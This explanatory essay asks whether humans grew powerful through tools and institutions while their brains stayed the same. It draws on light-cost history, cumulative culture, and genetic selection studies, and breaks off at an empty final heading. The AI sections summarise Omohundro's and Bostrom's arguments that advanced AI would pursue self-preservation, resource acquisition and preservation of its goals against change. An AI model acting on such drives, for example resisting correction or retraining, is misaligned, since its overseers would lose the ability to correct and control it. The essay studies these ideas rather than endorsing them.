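# How people gained power through tools and institutions without changing their brains, and what that suggests about AI

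## The claim that people grew powerful with the same brains

People today can do far more than people could ten thousand years ago. They cross oceans in a few hours and treat infections that used to kill. The usual explanation is that people gained writing, institutions, science and machines while their brains stayed the same. This claim interests researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) because, if it is true, human history contains a case in which an agent became far more powerful while its mind, and perhaps its aims, did not change.

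### The falling price of light

Most gains of this kind are hard to quantify. Artificial light is easier, because the light from a campfire and a bulb can both be measured in lumens, the standard unit of light output. In the 1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how long a person had to work at different dates to get 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off in 70 minutes.

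Tim Harford writes in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* that Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the flicker with a light meter. Nordhaus then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil, and an eggcup of it burned all day, more brightly than the wood. He also tracked down economic data from ancient Babylon, according to the NPR reporters Kestenbaum and Goldstein.

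The HumanProgress article *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reports Nordhaus's estimates for the Paleolithic, 1800, 1900 and 1992. The entries below for 1750 BCE and 1950 are converted from figures by the writer Matt Ridley, which Big Think quotes as light earned per hour of work. For 1800, Ridley's and Nordhaus's figures agree closely.

| Date | Light source | Hours of work for 1,000 lumen-hours |
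|---|---|---|
| Paleolithic | wood fire | 58 |
| 1750 BCE | sesame-oil lamp | about 42 |
| 1800 | tallow candle | 5.4 |
| 1900 | carbon-filament bulb | 0.22 |
| 1950 | incandescent bulb | about 0.0019 |
| 1992 | compact fluorescent bulb | 0.00012 |

The 1992 figure comes to less than half a second. In Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026), which starts at 100,000 BCE, the labour needed to produce a given amount of light fell by a factor of about 480,000 over the whole series. It fell about elevenfold between the wood fire and 1800, and then about 45,000-fold in under two centuries.

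Light became cheaper mainly because people found better ways of turning energy into light. By Nordhaus's measurements, an open fire yields 0.00235 lumens per watt and a 1992 fluorescent bulb about 68, a ratio of roughly 29,000. Cheaper energy accounts for the remaining factor of about 17. Efficiency also mattered more in Britain, where Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* estimates that fuel and electricity prices fell tenfold from 1300 to 2000 while efficiency rose nearly 1,400-fold.

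The gain in light is unusually large. An hour's work also buys more food and clothing than it once did, but nowhere near 480,000 times more. Light is still a useful example because so little of the gain happened inside the heads of the people who enjoy it. When Thomas Edison lit up about a square mile of Lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882, he was standing in the office of the banker J. P. Morgan, who with other investors had paid for the power plant. Edison needed patents, companies and banks, as Kestenbaum and Goldstein point out, and all of them already existed. Someone who flips a switch today relies on the power system and the institutions behind it without needing to know how a lamp works.

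### "The same body and brain"

The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the usual view its best-known wording in 2000, when he said that humans had undergone no biological change in 40,000 or 50,000 years. PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?* quotes the rest of his remark: "Everything we call culture and civilization we've built with the same body and brain." Cave paintings, jewellery and much better tools appeared in Europe at roughly the start of that period. In Gould's account, human evolution from then on was cultural. People made warmer clothes instead of growing more hair, and they taught their children what they knew, so each generation did not have to rediscover it.

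Many scientists shared the view. McAuliffe (2009) called it "practically doctrine" in *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To*, an article about researchers who were challenging it. A neuroscience textbook from Macmillan similarly describes human behaviour as continuing to change quickly long after the modern brain had evolved.

The argument for this claim is mostly that brains have had little time to change. The psychologist Steven Pinker told PBS that people have spent only a small fraction of their evolutionary past in anything like a modern environment. A trait that depends on a single mutation, such as blue eyes, can spread quickly. Pinker doubts that a new emotion or mental faculty could, since many genes would have to change together. He also calls the view a simplifying assumption, which is weaker than a finding, and geneticists have since reported a good deal of recent selection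 in human DNA.

### Power, intelligence and techne

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach goals, such as a person, arguably a company, or possibly an AI system. An agent's power is how far it can achieve its goals. Intelligence is a narrower term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

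In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of one individual, from *techne*, a more general problem-solving ability that includes technological artefacts. The distinction fits the history of light well. They restate the usual view in these terms, saying that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while human techne has improved considerably. They also hold that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. That seems right, since two equally intelligent people can differ hugely in what they can get done if only one of them has a laboratory.

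*Amplification* is a gain in what an agent can do that comes from things outside its mind, such as notes, tools, helpers or organisations. Paper amplifies a clerk who uses it to multiply two six-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads. But the clerk also had to learn long multiplication, and learning changes the brain. Techne can therefore rise through amplification or through learning, and it usually rises through both at once. A cheap lamp is close to pure amplification, while literacy also depends on learning.

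### Four meanings of "the same brain"

Gould was talking about biology, which in practice means inherited biology. Others who repeat the phrase often mean something else, and it can have at least four meanings.

A population has kept the same genes, in the sense meant here, if the mix of gene variants affecting the brain has not changed in any way that matters. If Gould was right, a baby from 40,000 years ago who grew up in a modern city would learn to read, drive and do algebra like anyone else. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from DNA.

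Whether people have kept the same wiring depends on how closely one looks. People have plausibly had the same brain layers and cell types for a very long time. But while genes guide how a brain grows, experience changes the connections between its cells throughout life, so nobody's connections stay the same from one year to the next. Bostrom imagines the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side. Under a microscope, both would have the same layers and types of neuron, and an observer might not be able to tell which was whose. He adds in a footnote that differences too small to notice by eye can matter a great deal to how a brain works.

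If "the same brains" means the same skills, the test is what people can do without their tools. A forager and an accountant may have equivalent genes and still differ in almost everything they can do unaided, with each unable to do tasks the other finds easy. Explaining modern power by tools alone assumes that the skills in people's heads account for little of it, and the clerk's skill at long multiplication is a reason to check that assumption.

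Values are what people want for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Whether people in 1500 and people in 2000 had the same values may depend on which kind of values one counts. Nearly everyone has core motives such as hunger and attachment to their children, but learned values (norms and ideals that a person takes from a culture) differ between societies and can change within a lifetime.

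One of the four can change while another stays the same. Identical twins who grow up in different countries have the same genes but different skills, and perhaps different values. So even very good evidence that genes have stayed constant does not show that values have, and the argument about AI depends on values.

### Why students of AI care

A short argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro connects this claim to AI. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A month later he gave a ten-minute version in Memphis, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which his example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

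Suppose the robot can alter its own software. Making its algorithms more efficient would help it play better for as long as it exists, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But if the alteration also shifted its goals slightly, it would behave badly, judged by its current goals, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro concluded that such a system would study itself in detail before changing anything, and would try to make its own goals explicit. Its designers may have left those goals implicit in an algorithm, and a system that cannot locate its goals cannot easily tell which changes are safe.

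In its final form the argument uses a *utility function*, economists' term for a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. An agent that wants to score highly by its present function will almost always do worse if it switches to a different one. For example, a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would work against its old goal. Goal preservation, which means keeping one's present goals while becoming more capable, follows from this for most agents. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. The first is an agent whose utility function is about the function itself. The second is an agent so short of storage that it deletes parts of its goals it never expects to use. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adopts a taste for revenge and lets others see it in order to deter them.

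Bostrom generalised the idea and called it *instrumental convergence*. Some means are useful for almost any final goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, goal preservation (which he calls goal-content integrity), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. He used the same argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher, summarising it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote that whatever raises an agent's chances of reaching its final goals, across many possible goals and environments, is likely to become one of its subgoals.

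Goal preservation and cognitive enhancement can conflict. An agent has reason to become more capable, but modifying its own mind to do so might also alter its goals, which it has reason to avoid. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that AI systems may not want to improve themselves. Omohundro was sure that they would, and thought attempts to stop them were almost hopeless.

The list contains a possible way around the problem, because it separates better technology from cognitive enhancement. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. In a footnote, he gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent that could get most of what it wanted from tools and helpers would have much less reason to modify its own mind. If the usual view is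 right, people became powerful by relying on tools and helpers in this way.

### The precedent as an argument

The human case then yields an argument with three premises:

1. Human power has risen enormously over the past ten thousand years.
2. Human brains stayed the same while it rose.
3. Human values stayed the same while it rose.
4. Therefore an agent can gain a great deal of power without any change to its goals.

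The conclusion concerns only what can happen, so one genuine case would establish it, just as one flight shows that flight is possible. We can't infer from it what any particular AI system will do. Jebari and Lundborg start from similar facts about people but draw a different lesson, about how slowly machines would overtake human techne.

The argument does not strictly need the premise that brains stayed the same. If people's power rose while their values held, then an agent's power can rise while its values hold, whatever happened to its genes or its wiring. The premise adds an explanation, that values held because the growth in power took place outside the brain. It is also where people most often make an unsupported step. They establish that genes have changed little, call this "the same brain", and then assume that people still want the same things.

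The argument depends more on the premise about values, and it is unclear which agent that premise describes. No single person lived through the whole rise from the wood fire to the fluorescent bulb. A society, or a long succession of societies, grew powerful, and goals passed between generations through upbringing, which is far less exact than copying a file. If a medieval weaver's great-great-grandchildren want different things from the weaver, it is not obvious whether an agent's goals changed or new agents replaced an old one. Historians have argued that churches and markets changed what people wanted, which would weaken the premise under either reading.

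Even if values did drift, that need not count heavily against the conclusion, since people have rarely tried very hard to prevent it. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals and values drift, in many cases perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. For example, someone who does not yet care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. An AI system that guarded its goals closely would be in a different position from that parent, as would an institution whose members took pains to enforce its founding charter.

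Writing, markets and computers added to human power in different ways, so each premise may hold up better in some periods than in others. A test of the argument has to take the periods one at a time, beginning with people who had no writing.

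## Before writing: knowledge held by groups

People lived without writing for nearly all of their history. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old, and writing dates only from about 3300 BCE. By then people had settled places as harsh as Ice Age Tasmania, which they reached about 34,000 years ago. They relied on knowledge they kept in their heads and passed on by showing and telling.

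### What skulls can show

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers scan fossil skulls and model the space inside them. The model, called an *endocast*, shows the brain's size and outline. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, analysed endocasts from 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. Brain size had reached the modern range by 300,000 years ago. The Jebel Irhoud skulls held around 1,400 millilitres, according to the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018). Their braincases were long, like those of Neanderthals, while those of people today are round. Only fossils younger than 35,000 years were as round as ours, and Neubauer and colleagues concluded that the modern shape emerged gradually between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

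The growth of the face also affects the shape of the braincase, so a rounder braincase need not mean a different brain. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, separated the two influences by studying children. The brain nearly stops growing at five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. The researchers restored the skull of a child who died at Herto in Ethiopia about 160,000 years ago, aged six or seven, and compared this child and two other fossil children with living children. The fossil children's endocasts did not differ significantly from those of modern children, but the fossil adults' endocasts did differ from those of modern adults. The researchers inferred that the brain had its modern structure by 160,000 years ago and that large faces had stretched the adult skulls. However,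 a sample of three children could reveal only a large difference.

Neubauer had already rejected the idea that changes in the face caused the braincase to become rounder, arguing in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* that large brains and modern faces both appeared long before the rounding began. Zollikofer and colleagues measured faces that were modern in form but still much larger than ours, so the two groups disagree partly about what counts as a modern face. Genetic evidence also suggests that the brain was involved. In *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019) linked braincase roundness to Neanderthal gene variants that affect genes involved in making nerve cells and insulating their fibres.

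On either account, the brain had its present size and outer shape well before farming began. Endocasts can show little else. Neubauer calls them "mute about internal brain organization", and they certainly cannot show what a person knew or wanted.

### Learning what nobody could invent alone

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and skill that build up over generations until no one person could recreate them in a lifetime. For example, making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, took 14 steps, seven tools, four types of wood and six other materials. A clever person stranded there without teachers would probably never work out the whole procedure, but an ordinary child who grew up among arrow-makers could learn it.

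Other people were the first amplifier of human ability that required no change to the brain. A child born into a group that knows more will grow up able to do more, with the same genes. Learning from others is a less pure case of amplification than using a lamp, because the knowledge ends up inside the learner's mind.

Learning on this scale does seem to need a particular kind of brain. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children should have done better on every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, but mainly on social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from others, since the children had not yet been to school.

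| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks (space, quantities, causes) | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks (copying, communication, reading intentions) | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The chimpanzees even beat the children at using a stick to fetch a reward and at adding quantities. In one social task, participants watched someone solve a simple but unobvious problem and then tried it themselves, much as an apprentice does. A human ran every test, which may have helped the children by making the experimenter's gestures and gaze easier for them to read. The results still fit the idea that human toddlers stand out for their talent for learning from other people. Debates about AI also use this comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees.

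### A model of losing skills

If groups hold knowledge, a group should be able to lose it without anyone becoming less intelligent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 3,000 years later, after which bone tools disappeared.

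Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained the losses with a model in which everybody in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Copying is imperfect. A learner typically ends up worse than the model by an amount *a*, but results vary by an amount *b*, and a few learners do better than the person they copied through luck or experiment. If *N* is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

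change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The logarithm comes from picking the best performer out of *N* people. Henrich drew learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. With this curve, the best of *N* people is *b* ln *N* above the average. The next generation copies that person and typically falls short by *a*, but the long tail pulls the average 0.577*b* above the typical result. Average skill therefore changes by *b* ln *N* − *a* + 0.577*b* per generation.

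Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens when ln *N* = *a*/*b* − 0.577. The threshold is therefore

*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

A skill improves when there are more learners than this threshold and decays when there are fewer. If *a*/*b* is 8, the threshold is about 1,670 people. Raising *a*/*b* by 1 multiplies the threshold by about 2.7, so slightly harder skills need much larger groups. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given craft, based on a total population of 4,000 and a division of labour between men and women. The table shows the formula's results when a pool of 4,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, with changes in units of *b*.

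| Difficulty (*a*/*b*) | Threshold *N*\* | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 620 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | about 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

The easiest skill in the table keeps improving after the drop, but more slowly, while the middle one starts to decay. This fits the odd finding that Tasmanian stone tools improved somewhat while bone tools disappeared. But the values of *a*/*b* are illustrative. Henrich did not measure them for any real tool and hoped archaeologists would do so by experiment.

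Henrich explicitly assumes that people's evolved mental abilities are the same everywhere. In his model, a population's techne rises or falls with the number of people who learn from one another, even if individual brains stay the same.

Tasmania may also offer a little evidence about how values change. Fish bones were common in deposits 8,000 to 5,000 years old but had vanished by 3,800 years ago. European visitors later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the thought of eating fish. If their ancestors had fished, Tasmanians lost their taste for fish as well as the skill of catching them. However, one archaeologist has argued that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

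### From population to progress

The same reasoning can explain growth as well as loss. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that technology should advance faster in a larger population, because it contains more potential inventors and everyone can use an idea that one person has. He combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can feed. If the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps up with technology, then a world with twice as many people grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The formula implies an infinite population at a finite date, so it can only describe part of history.

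Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a similar feedback between population and technology. They add that small, isolated societies invent little and also tend to lose complex technology by chance. In both accounts progress can speed up without individuals becoming more inventive, so faster progress in the historical record is not by itself evidence that brains improved.

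### Does group size matter in practice?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the model and the Tasmanian case. They pointed out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the model no longer links population size to skill if people copy only their parents or whatever is most common. They also argued that a shrinking population could make up for lost talent by practising more.

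Their objection about Tasmania is more damaging. The only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making is the bone point, which they made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They kept making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. The critics also say Tasmanians had seaworthy bark canoes, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed by swimming. If the skill Tasmanians gave up was an easy one, the model explains the wrong pattern.

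Vaesen and colleagues then counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival factor, such as the risk of food shortage. Two found that population size mattered. In one, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found more complex toolkits in larger populations among ten fisher-farmer groups in Oceania. The other covered 45 small-scale food-producing groups from several continents. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The other six of the eight studies found no effect of population size once they accounted for rival factors, and four of them found a link only with environmental risk. Even the two positive results might reflect specialisation, since larger societies have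 more full-time craftspeople.

Henrich, Boyd, Kline and colleagues replied later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They noted that Henrich's paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only a fraction *p* of the time, the rate of change is multiplied by *p*, but the threshold stays the same. The effect vanishes only if nobody ever copies a better performer, and studies of foragers suggest that people do. The Aka, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. This answers the criticism of the formula fairly well. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper because it needed a detailed review of the evidence, and added that little in the theory depended on that case.

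They also argued that the theory concerns the number of people who share information, which a census of one group can badly underestimate. That is reasonable, since Fuegians traded styles and techniques with larger groups to the north. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always tell a critic who finds no link that the groups were in contact. A fair test would need a separate measure of contact.

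Laboratory experiments can control how many people each learner can copy. Maxime Derex and three colleagues reported in 2013 that group size influenced cultural complexity, and Henrich and colleagues cite this as a demonstration of the Tasmanian effect. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the reverse in an experiment with paper planes. Flight distance improved over generations when each learner had one person to copy, but not when learners had two or four. The larger groups did produce better planes, but people seemed unable to pick out and copy the best ones, perhaps because the extra examples overloaded their memory. An apprentice with years to watch a master may not have that problem.

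Larger populations and more contact with other groups probably help people keep difficult skills, though this is clearer for farmers than for foragers. On present evidence, these factors do not explain the Tasmanian case.

### When culture changed the brain

The period before writing was long enough for tools and brains to shape each other. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, point out that brains tripled in size during the period covered by the stone-tool record. The earliest tools came hundreds of thousands of years before brains began to expand. After about 2 million years ago, tool-making became more common as brains and bodies grew, and both tools and brain size changed further around 1.7 million and 0.7 million years ago. Useful skills give an advantage to people who learn well, and better learners can sustain harder skills, so over enough generations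 tool use changes a population's genes.

Brain size was no longer an obstacle by 300,000 years ago, but researchers disagree about whether later advances needed other biological changes. Tools changed much faster after about 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and one explanation is that the brain gained a new capacity, such as better working memory. *The Acheulean handaxe* raises a difficulty for this idea. Markers of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. An inherited improvement should not come and go like that, though knowledge held by small groups could.

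The gains made before writing are therefore a weaker example of people gaining power without changing their brains than the gains since farming began. By then, brains already had their modern size and shape, though some of the genes behind them may still have been changing.

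## Ten thousand years of genetic change: claims and evidence, 2005 to 2026

In September 2005 geneticists at the University of Chicago announced that two genes linked to brain size were still evolving. If they were right, Gould was wrong to say that humans had not changed biologically in 40,000 or 50,000 years. Over the next two years, no evidence supported their idea that the genes were evolving because of their effects on the brain. But evidence for recent change in human genes kept growing, and in 2026 a large study of ancient DNA found signs of it in variants that affect the brain.

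### Two genes and the size of the brain

The genes are microcephalin and ASPM. If either gene does not work at all, a person has microcephaly, a brain much smaller than normal. Bruce Lahn's team in Chicago compared versions of both genes in more than 1,000 people from 59 populations. According to UChicago Medicine's *University of Chicago researchers find human brain still evolving* (2005), one family of microcephalin variants arose about 37,000 years ago and now occurs in about 70% of people. A similar family of ASPM variants arose about 5,800 years ago and occurs in about 30%.

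Copies of a gene pick up small mutations as people pass them on, so nearly identical copies must descend from a recent common ancestor. A recent variant seldom becomes common by luck, so the team concluded that natural selection had favoured both. They were more cautious about why, and warned that the variants might have nothing to do with intelligence.

Researchers soon looked for an effect on the brain. Bower, in *Evolving genes may not size up brain*, reports that the neurologist Roger Woods and colleagues scanned the brains of 120 healthy adults and found no link between the variants and brain size. A sample of 120 could easily miss a small effect. Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues (2007), in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained*, used 2,393 people and found no detectable link between the variants and IQ. That sample was probably large enough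 to detect a variant that explained even 0.5% of the differences in scores. Lahn, whose team had made the original claim, was a co-author.

The evidence for selection also weakened. Lahn's team had judged the ASPM pattern unusual by comparing it with computer simulations of how genes vary without selection. Yu, Hill and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM"*, compared ASPM with many other places in real genomes and found nothing unusual about it. Simulations can mislead if they assume the wrong population history, because a population that shrinks and then spreads can carry a variant that gives no advantage to high frequency.

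### The case that evolution had sped up

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), the anthropologist John Hawks and four colleagues searched 3.9 million variable sites in living people's DNA for variants that had spread quickly. Chromosomes swap segments in every generation, which gradually shortens the stretch of DNA inherited along with a variant. A variant that is common but still sits in a long intact stretch must therefore have spread quickly. The team found hundreds of apparent cases from the last 40,000 years.

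The team then asked whether selection could always have worked at this rate. If it had, many older variants would have spread to everyone long ago, each carrying its neighbouring DNA along and wiping out the variation there. Human genomes would then show at least ten times less variation than they do. The team concluded that selection had accelerated. Hawks put the rate over the past 5,000 years at roughly 100 times that of any other period, according to a University of Wisconsin article (Mattmiller, 2007).

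Hawks and his colleagues proposed two causes. Farming and migration exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates, and a more than hundredfold increase in population produced more useful mutations. The second explanation resembles Kremer's argument that a larger population has more inventors.

In a later essay, *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks lists several weaknesses of such early searches. They could detect only new and strongly favoured mutations, and their statistical models often assumed a population that did not move or mix. The selected genes he mentions mostly affect skin colour, digestion, kidneys and immunity, so faster evolution did not necessarily mean a different brain.

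### Whether brains shrank

A separate dispute concerned brain size. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size* (2021), the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and three colleagues argued that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They analysed 987 skulls, the oldest from an ape that lived almost 10 million years ago, using a statistical method for finding when a trend changes. They based their explanation partly on ants, whose brains evolve along with the social organisation of the colony. Brains use a lot of energy, and people who can rely on what others know may not need such large ones. If so, relying on shared knowledge changed the brain by making part of it unnecessary.

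Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) rejected the finding that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. Only 23 of the skulls in the original sample dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and those came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which developed complex societies at different times. More than half of the sample dated from the most recent hundred years. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens*, averaged the skulls within each century so that the recent ones would not dominate, and found no change around 3,000 years ago or at any other date. They concluded that brain size had been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

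DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that the averaging gives a single skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They added 15 skulls from the disputed period, removed a questionable collection, and compared 136 skulls older than 11,700 years with recent ones. The old skulls averaged 1,458 cubic centimetres, and brains today are about 100 to 150 cubic centimetres smaller. Maciej Henneberg's earlier survey of some 14,000 skulls had reported a similar loss, mostly in the last 3,000 years.

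DeSilva and colleagues have good evidence that brains are smaller now than in the Ice Age. Their evidence for when brains shrank is weaker, because the difference they found between skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago could also result from a decline several thousand years earlier. A smaller brain is not necessarily less able. Bodies shrank over the same period, and men's brains are on average 3 to 4% larger than women's, although the sexes do about equally well on IQ tests.

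### Polygenic scores, and how they can mislead

Skull size is a crude guide to what a brain can do. Since about 2015 researchers have had another tool, which starts from living people. They take DNA from a very large number of volunteers, record some trait such as height or years of schooling, and test each common gene variant to see whether people who carry it have slightly more or less of the trait. Each variant's effect is usually tiny. A *polygenic score* adds them up:

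score = (copies of variant 1 × its estimated effect) + (copies of variant 2 × its estimated effect) + …

Everyone carries zero, one or two copies of each variant. Researchers can calculate a score for anyone with a readable genome, including someone who died 8,000 years ago. Hawks says the calculation is trivial and the hard question is whether the result means anything.

One reason it might not is *population structure*, which means that people with different ancestry differ in many variants for reasons unrelated to the trait. If northerners in some country are taller only because they eat better, any variant that is more common in the north will look like a variant for height. The error in each variant's estimated effect is small, but thousands of these errors point the same way, so a score that adds up the estimates partly measures northern ancestry. A researcher who compares northern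 and southern scores will find a large difference and may conclude that selection made northerners tall.

Several groups had reported strong signs of selection on height in Europe, but two papers in 2019 showed that population structure had inflated the signal. Bird's *Not so Fst* (2025) discusses the same problem in genetic scores for education. In a 2021 comparison of populations, Bird found a sign of selection with scores built from unrelated people but not with scores built from siblings. Siblings have the same ancestors, and chance decides which of their parents' variants each one inherits, so comparing them largely avoids the problem.

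Migration also makes ancient DNA harder to interpret, because it can change average genetic scores without any selection. Farmers from Anatolia replaced much of Europe's hunter-gatherer population, and herders from the steppe arrived about 5,000 years ago. Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, traced height differences between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of steppe ancestry. Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues (2022) made an early claim about intelligence in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*. They calculated scores for 827 ancient Europeans and found that those for height and intelligence rose after farming began. But they found these trends by correlating scores with dates, and a change in ancestry could produce such a correlation.

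### Fifteen thousand ancient genomes

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, April 2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues set out to separate the effects of selection from those of migration. They used DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, including about 10,000 whose DNA had not been reported before. David Reich, who led the group, was one of the critics of the ASPM claim in 2007.

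They were looking for *directional selection*, which pushes a variant's frequency steadily one way. For each of 9.7 million variants they fitted an equation of this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *s* × *t* + *g*

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in an ancient person's population, *t* is the date in units of 58 years (two generations), and *α* is a constant. The term *g* stands for ancestry. The researchers measured how closely every person in the sample was related to every other, and *g* captures whatever that relatedness can predict. If a variant became common only because newcomers brought it, *g* should account for the rise. If it kept becoming more common among people of similar ancestry, the equation fits better when *s*, the strength of selection, is above zero.

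The typical strength of selection they found was 0.86%. By the equation, a variant that starts at a frequency of 10% reaches about 33% after ten thousand years of selection at that strength.

They also had to decide how strong a signal of selection had to be to count, since the usual statistical threshold would have let through many false ones. In living people, variants with stronger signals were more likely to affect a known trait, up to a point where the proportion levelled off. They set their threshold at that point, reasoning that false signals had run out there.

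This left 479 places in the genome, or *loci*, each with a probability above 99% of having been under selection. In earlier scans, Le, Smith and colleagues had found 25 (*1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, 2022) and Irving-Pease and colleagues had found 21. The strongest effects involve immunity. For example, the main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20% over the last 4,000 years, presumably because it protected people against some infection. Akbari and colleagues also rejected 20 of the 38 loci that earlier scans had reported outside the main immune region, mostly because those scans had not fully corrected for ancestry.

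### What happened to the scores

The same group calculated how polygenic scores for 563 traits had changed. The table gives some of their results in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. A change of 1 means the average score moved by one modern standard deviation in ten thousand years. The margins of error are about 0.1.

| Trait in people today | Change in average score over 10,000 years |
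|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Results on intelligence tests | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |
| Height | no significant trend |
| Brain volume | no significant trend |

The genetic score for height shows a very strong trend over time, but the trend disappears after correction for ancestry. The rise in height scores that Kuijpers and colleagues reported may therefore have come from migration.

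The scores for test results, schooling and income rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and the increase then slowed towards zero. No small set of genes accounts for the rise, since the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 loci before the three signals were no longer statistically significant. This helps explain how scores for brain-related traits could change so much even though the 479 strongest loci showed no particular concentration of variants for psychiatric or behavioural traits.

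Akbari and colleagues worried that ancestry might still be misleading them, so they made two further checks on schooling, the trait for which they had the most data. In the first, they used estimates of the variants' effects from studies of East Asians, which the history of migration within ancient Europe cannot have distorted. The rise in the schooling score remained, with odds against chance of more than 10,000 to 1.

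Their other check used family studies, which can separate a variant's effect on the person who carries it from its effect through the parents. For instance, parents with certain variants may read more to their children, which helps even a child who did not inherit the variants. The score for direct effects also rose, but this evidence is much weaker. Without selection, chance would produce results like these about 2 or 3 times in 100. The family samples were small, and larger ones would be the most useful addition to the evidence.

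### How much difference it would make

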